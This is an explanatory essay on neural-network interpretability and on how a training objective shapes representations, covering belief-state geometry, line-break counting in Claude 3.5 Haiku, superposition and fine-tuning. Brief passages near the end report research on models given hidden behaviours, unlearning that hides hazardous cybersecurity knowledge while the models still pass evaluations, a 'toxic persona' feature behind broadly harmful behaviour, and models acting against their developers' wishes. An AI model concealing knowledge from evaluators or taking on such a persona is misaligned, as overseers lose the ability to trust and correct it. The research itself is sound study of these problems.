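Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, made an unusually detailed prediction of this kind. They trained small transformers, the type of network used in most language models, on symbols from artificial sources. Each source was a hidden Markov process, which moves at random between a few hidden states and emits a symbol with each move. An observer who sees only the symbols can predict best by keeping track of a belief, meaning a probability for each hidden state, and updating it after every symbol:

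new belief in state j ∝ Σᵢ (belief in state i) × (probability that state i emits this symbol and moves to j)

Suppose a source repeats the pattern 0, 1, R, where R is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Its three hidden states are the three positions in the pattern. An observer who starts at a random moment considers all three equally likely. The table shows the observer's belief before seeing any symbols and after seeing each of two pairs of symbols.

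| Symbols seen | Fixed 0 is next | Fixed 1 is next | Random symbol is next | Probability that the next symbol is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

All three beliefs give the same prediction for the next symbol, so a network could discard the differences between them without increasing its loss on that symbol. But if the next symbol is 0, the differences affect the one after it. After 0, 1, 0 the following symbol must be 0, and after 1, 0, 0 it must be 1. A network that had discarded the difference couldn't predict both correctly. To keep its loss low over a whole sequence, it needs information about symbols beyond the next one.

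In the main experiment, the source had three hidden states and three symbols. Each belief about the hidden state is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one state. Each symbol moves every possible belief into a smaller, distorted copy of the triangle, and further symbols produce copies within copies. The possible beliefs therefore form a fractal, which Shai and colleagues calculated from the source alone.

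They then looked for this fractal in the transformer's residual stream, the list of activities that each layer reads and adds to. They used regression to find the weighted sums of its 64 activities that came closest to the correct beliefs, and the resulting points closely resembled the predicted fractal. A flexible regression might produce such a picture by accident, so they also fitted it on 20% of the inputs, tested it on the rest, and got similar results. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the picture collapsed to a point. The fractal also emerged gradually during training, so the architecture alone did not produce it.

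A second source emitted two random bits and then a third that showed whether the first two differed. There were 36 possible beliefs about the source's state, many of which gave the same prediction for the next symbol. The distances between the network's internal states matched the distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched the distances between next-symbol predictions (R² = 0.31). But Shai and colleagues found this geometry only when they combined the activities of all the layers. The theory implies that the network needs the information, but it doesn't specify where in the network the information will be.

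The theory doesn't determine the format of the information either. Rick Goldstein set the weights of a transformer by hand so that it solved the second task perfectly, but its beliefs could not be recovered by weighted sums of its activities. The loss doesn't explain why gradient descent found the simpler format. A regression can also undo any rotation of the activities, so even a perfect match would not determine the tuning of each unit.

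Later tests have supported the general result but also showed a larger role for the architecture. Keenan Pepper found the same geometry in recurrent networks. Mateusz Piotrowski, Shai and colleagues (2025) showed that a transformer's first layer departs from the ideal geometry. The formula above updates the belief one symbol at a time, but an attention layer processes earlier symbols in parallel. When the researchers included this limit in their equations, they could predict the altered geometry in detail.

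All these sources were tiny. For natural language, the space of beliefs would have far more dimensions than the residual stream, so a model could hold only a compressed version, which nobody knows how to calculate. Shai and colleagues also did not test whether the transformer uses the beliefs in its calculations.

### Counting characters to the end of a line

A case from a full-sized model shows how far the same objective can guide researchers when they can't derive the answer. Many documents have lines of a fixed maximum width, so a language model trained on them has to predict where each line will break. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In one example, the lines are at most 50 characters wide, the current line has 42, and the next word needs ten, including its space and full stop, so the model should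 predict a line break. But the model receives each token as a number that doesn't indicate the token's length.

The task implies that the model needs some estimate of the space left on the line and the next word's length. Gurnee and colleagues used a method that learns a large dictionary of features from the model's activity. A feature is a pattern of activity across many units that stands for some property of the input. Ten features had tuning curves for the number of characters so far in the line. One, for instance, was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. The curves were wider at higher counts, as they are for neurons tuned to number in animals.

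The researchers also averaged the model's early activity at each count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of its variance. Removing these dimensions had a large effect on the model's predictions only where a line break came next. Replacing the activity for one count with the average activity for another changed whether the model predicted a break, so the model uses this code.

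With a single dimension, the model would struggle to distinguish 41 from 42 unless the activity for 150 were enormous. A separate dimension for each count would use up much of the model's capacity. The curve is a compromise between these two schemes. Gurnee and colleagues simulated 100 points in six dimensions, where each point attracted its near neighbours and repelled the rest, and the points settled into a similar rippled curve. As in efficient coding, limited capacity helps to explain the form of the code, although the researchers built the simulation after they had seen the curve.

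The code also makes comparison easy. Suppose the model places each count on a circle, with two degrees per character. A count of 42 is then at 84 degrees and a line width of 50 is at 100 degrees. If a component rotates every count forward by 16 degrees, the rotated count lines up with the width when exactly eight characters remain, whatever the width. Haiku uses the same principle in more dimensions. It makes the comparison in attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens according to how well those tokens match the current one. The model stores the width at the previous line break, and the head attends to that break most strongly when the count is slightly below the width.

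Several heads do this with different offsets. One responds nearly the same way when five characters remain as when 17 do, but the sum of the heads' outputs distinguishes all the distances that matter. Later layers represent the remaining space and the length of the next word along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, such a boundary distinguished breaks from other tokens with a score of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

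Someone who knew only the loss could have guessed that the model would need to estimate the remaining space, but could not have deduced that it would count up and then compare the count with the line width, since counting down from the width would work equally well. The training data also had effects that the task would not suggest. Some of the heads that look back to the previous line break also respond to the marker "@@", which appears in records of code changes, where a line's text can start after it. Inserting this marker in ordinary prose disrupted the model's prediction of a line break, while most other pairs of characters had only moderate effects.

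A model's ability to predict line breaks also depends on more than its objective and size. In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a follow-up on publicly available models, size alone did not determine how well a model did this.

### "Just a next-token predictor"

Scott Alexander's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026) argues that people who dismiss language models' understanding by calling them just next-token predictors confuse the process that shaped a system with what happens inside it. Natural selection shaped human brains for reproduction, but someone doing a sum is not thinking about how to reproduce. Likewise, training Haiku to predict tokens gave it a way of rotating and comparing curves. Alexander also claims that brains learn mainly by predicting their next sensory input. This goes beyond the evidence, but his argument doesn't depend on it.

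A sceptic could answer that line breaks are a poor example. A line break is a token, so the elaborate mechanism still serves to predict the next token, and it need not involve any understanding. This is fair, but it gives up the inference that Alexander attacks. If the same objective can produce both shallow and sophisticated mechanisms, we can't infer from the objective which kind a model has.

The better objection is that the objective affects a model's behaviour, even on tasks that have nothing to do with likely text. In 2024 Tom McCoy and colleagues reasoned that a system trained to predict text should do worse when the correct answer is improbable text, even if the task has a single definite answer. They asked GPT-4, a model from 2023, to decode a simple cipher. It was right 51% of the time when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable one. A later model with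 further training in reasoning showed a similar but smaller effect.

"Next-token predictor" is therefore an informative description of how a model was made, and McCoy and colleagues used it to find a weakness they might otherwise have missed. Calling a model "just" a next-token predictor adds a claim about its internal mechanisms, which only measurement can support. Alexander's position allows for this, since he expects a system's strengths and weaknesses to depend on what it was trained to predict.

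### More features than units

A language model has to track very many properties of text, perhaps more than it has units. One proposed solution is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their patterns overlap.

For example, two units can represent three features if the features' patterns point in directions 120 degrees apart. When only the first feature is active, with a strength of 1, the readouts for the three features are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting negative values to zero gives the correct values, 1, 0 and 0. If the first two features are both active, the readouts are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both appear at half strength. Superposition therefore causes little error when the features rarely occur together. Whether it is beneficial depends on the statistics of the data and the number of units as well as on the loss.

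Researchers proposed superposition partly to explain polysemantic neurons, which respond to several seemingly unrelated things. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the two. A network with enough dimensions for all its features could still have polysemantic neurons if those features were rotated away from the neurons' axes.

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had helped to discover InceptionV1's curve detectors, challenged the evidence for both in an essay that the blog post *I Can See Everything* quotes at length. He thinks a famous InceptionV1 unit that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars detects a V shape that both share. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) had one main job and about 7% had two related jobs.

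In 2023, an automated method found good short explanations for only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026), Cammarata now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model. The two figures use different standards, so the gap between them doesn't directly measure improvement. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026), Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata's essay defines a single meaning too loosely and says several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

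Other recent work also favours single neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) cite their companion study, in which neurons rarely contributed two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once.

Cammarata attributes much of the remaining variety to what he calls recursive generalisation. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". If he is right, the neuron's tuning can be explained only by the sequence of steps that produced it during training. The next-token loss is compatible with both this account and superposition, so researchers have to examine units to settle the dispute.

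### Axes that come from the optimiser

The axes of a transformer's residual stream should be almost arbitrary. Every layer reads from the stream and writes to it through adjustable weights, so changes to those weights could cancel a rotation of the whole stream. Yet in trained language models, a few dimensions of the stream often take extreme values. In 2023 Nelson Elhage, Robert Lasenby and Christopher Olah investigated several possible causes and concluded that the most likely was Adam, an optimiser commonly used to train these models.

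Plain gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its slope. Adam also divides each change by the typical size of that weight's recent slopes. If two weights have slopes of 1 and 10, gradient descent changes the second ten times as much as the first, whereas Adam's first step changes both by the same amount. If we instead describe these weights with rotated axes, so that the whole slope lies along one axis, Adam's first step follows the slope exactly. Gradient descent moves in the same direction whichever axes we use, but Adam's direction depends on them, so Adam can give the original axes a special role.

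In 2024 Diego Caples and Rob Neuhaus trained small language models with both optimisers, and the extreme values appeared only with Adam. This may partly explain why de Varda and colleagues found that units in different language models matched slightly better before rotation than after. A dimension can respond unusually without corresponding to anything the task requires.

### The same output from different units

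Even when training reliably produces a kind of tuning, the network may not need it. Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos tested this for class selectivity in 2020. They measured each unit's selectivity as

(response to its best category − average response to the others) / (sum of the two)

A unit with an average response of 3 to dogs and 1 to everything else has a class selectivity score of 0.5. Leavitt and Morcos added this score to the loss of image classifiers, so that training would either raise or lower it. In one network, they cut selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without reducing accuracy, and nearly to zero while reducing accuracy by only about 2%. In another, reducing selectivity improved accuracy. Raising selectivity above its usual level made the networks less accurate.

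Ordinary training for classification therefore produces more selectivity than classification requires. A later study involving both researchers found that selective units appeared within the first few passes through the training data, and that silencing them did the most harm during that period. Some of the selectivity in the trained network may therefore be left over from early learning. These experiments concern selectivity for the task's categories, so they don't show that a network could do without units tuned to edges or textures.

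A feature can also account for more of the units' activity than its usefulness warrants. Andrew Lampinen, Stephanie Chan and Katherine Hermann (2024) trained networks to report several features of each input, some easy to compute and some hard, using data designed to make the features equally important for the task. The networks learned to report all of them accurately, but the easy features, and those learned earlier, accounted for much more of the variation in hidden activity. Someone who ranked the features by their effect on the units would wrongly conclude that the hard ones mattered less to the task.

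Akarsh Kumar and colleagues (2025) compared networks that had nearly identical outputs but were developed in different ways. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose images they liked and the site produced variations on them. Each image was the output of a small network that turned a pixel's position into a colour. The researchers then used gradient descent to train networks of the same design to produce the same images. Every hidden unit also produces a picture, so they could see what it contributed.

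The evolved network that produced a skull image had units that reflected the skull's symmetry and parts, and changing a single weight could open or close the mouth. In the trained network, the hidden units produced disorganised pictures, and similar changes mostly distorted the image. The two skull images alone give no reason to expect this difference. It cannot be attributed to gradient descent alone, because the visitors who evolved the first network were not aiming for a skull and selected many simpler images along the way. The experiment does not test the hypothesis that large models have similarly disorganised internals.

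### Changing the objective after pretraining

Most language models are trained on more than one objective. After pretraining a model on next-token prediction, developers usually fine-tune it on examples of the behaviour they want, and often apply reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. So the last objective may have had little to do with how most units acquired their tuning.

Shone and Dunlap compared neurons in fine-tuned models, including some deliberately given hidden behaviours, with the same neurons before fine-tuning. They conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. They also examined models trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. The models met the new objective, so their scores on it would not have shown that the knowledge was still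 there.

Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found similar evidence in models that became broadly harmful after narrow training, such as training on incorrect advice. A "toxic persona" feature strongly controlled this behaviour. Before fine-tuning, the feature was active on text such as quotations from morally dubious characters. Fine-tuning made the model use it in ordinary conversations.

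Constantin Venhoff and colleagues (2025) tested whether models trained to reason through reinforcement learning had acquired new abilities or learned when to use old ones. They added patterns of activity associated with steps such as checking a result to pretrained models without this training, and used a reasoning model to choose when to add them. In the best case, this closed 91% of the gap in performance on mathematics problems between the two kinds of model while altering only 12% of the tokens. The reasoning model still supplied the skill of choosing the right moment, so the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning adds nothing.

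Later training can also create features. Julian Minder, Clément Dumas and colleagues (2025) found features specific to a model fine-tuned for conversation, including some for false information and for refusing requests. But they also showed that a common method of comparing models had wrongly labelled many shared features as new. The evidence so far suggests that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning mostly change when a model uses its existing features, though they also add some. We therefore expect many of the model's units to reflect the pretraining objective even if its behaviour mainly reflects the later objectives.

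### What knowing the loss is good for

The objective is most useful for generating hypotheses. For wrapped text, it implies that a model needs information about how much space remains on the line, and that damaging this information should raise the loss at line breaks and hardly anywhere else. Gurnee and colleagues confirmed the second prediction. But they made little progress when they began by testing for the quantities they expected. They looked for a mixture of position and line width that the model does not represent cleanly, and they did not expect the width to be stored only at the line breaks. They made progress after finding the features with a method that didn't rely on their guesses.

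Dictionaries of features can score well even on networks with random weights, so a high score alone doesn't show that training for the objective produced the features. Silencing a feature, or comparing the network before and after training, is more informative.

Nobody has a complete account of how a large model works, even with the loss, the weights and every unit's activity available. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which defends the search for such an account, acknowledges that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests of an explanation. One such test replaces parts of a model in ways that should make no difference if the explanation is right, then checks whether performance suffers.

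Two leading teams have moved away from that search. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems and measuring progress on them. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to understand models' mechanisms fully but now concentrates more on work that could improve safety immediately or within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Another is that some models have behaved in ways their developers did not want, and the team needs to examine their internal activity to find out why.
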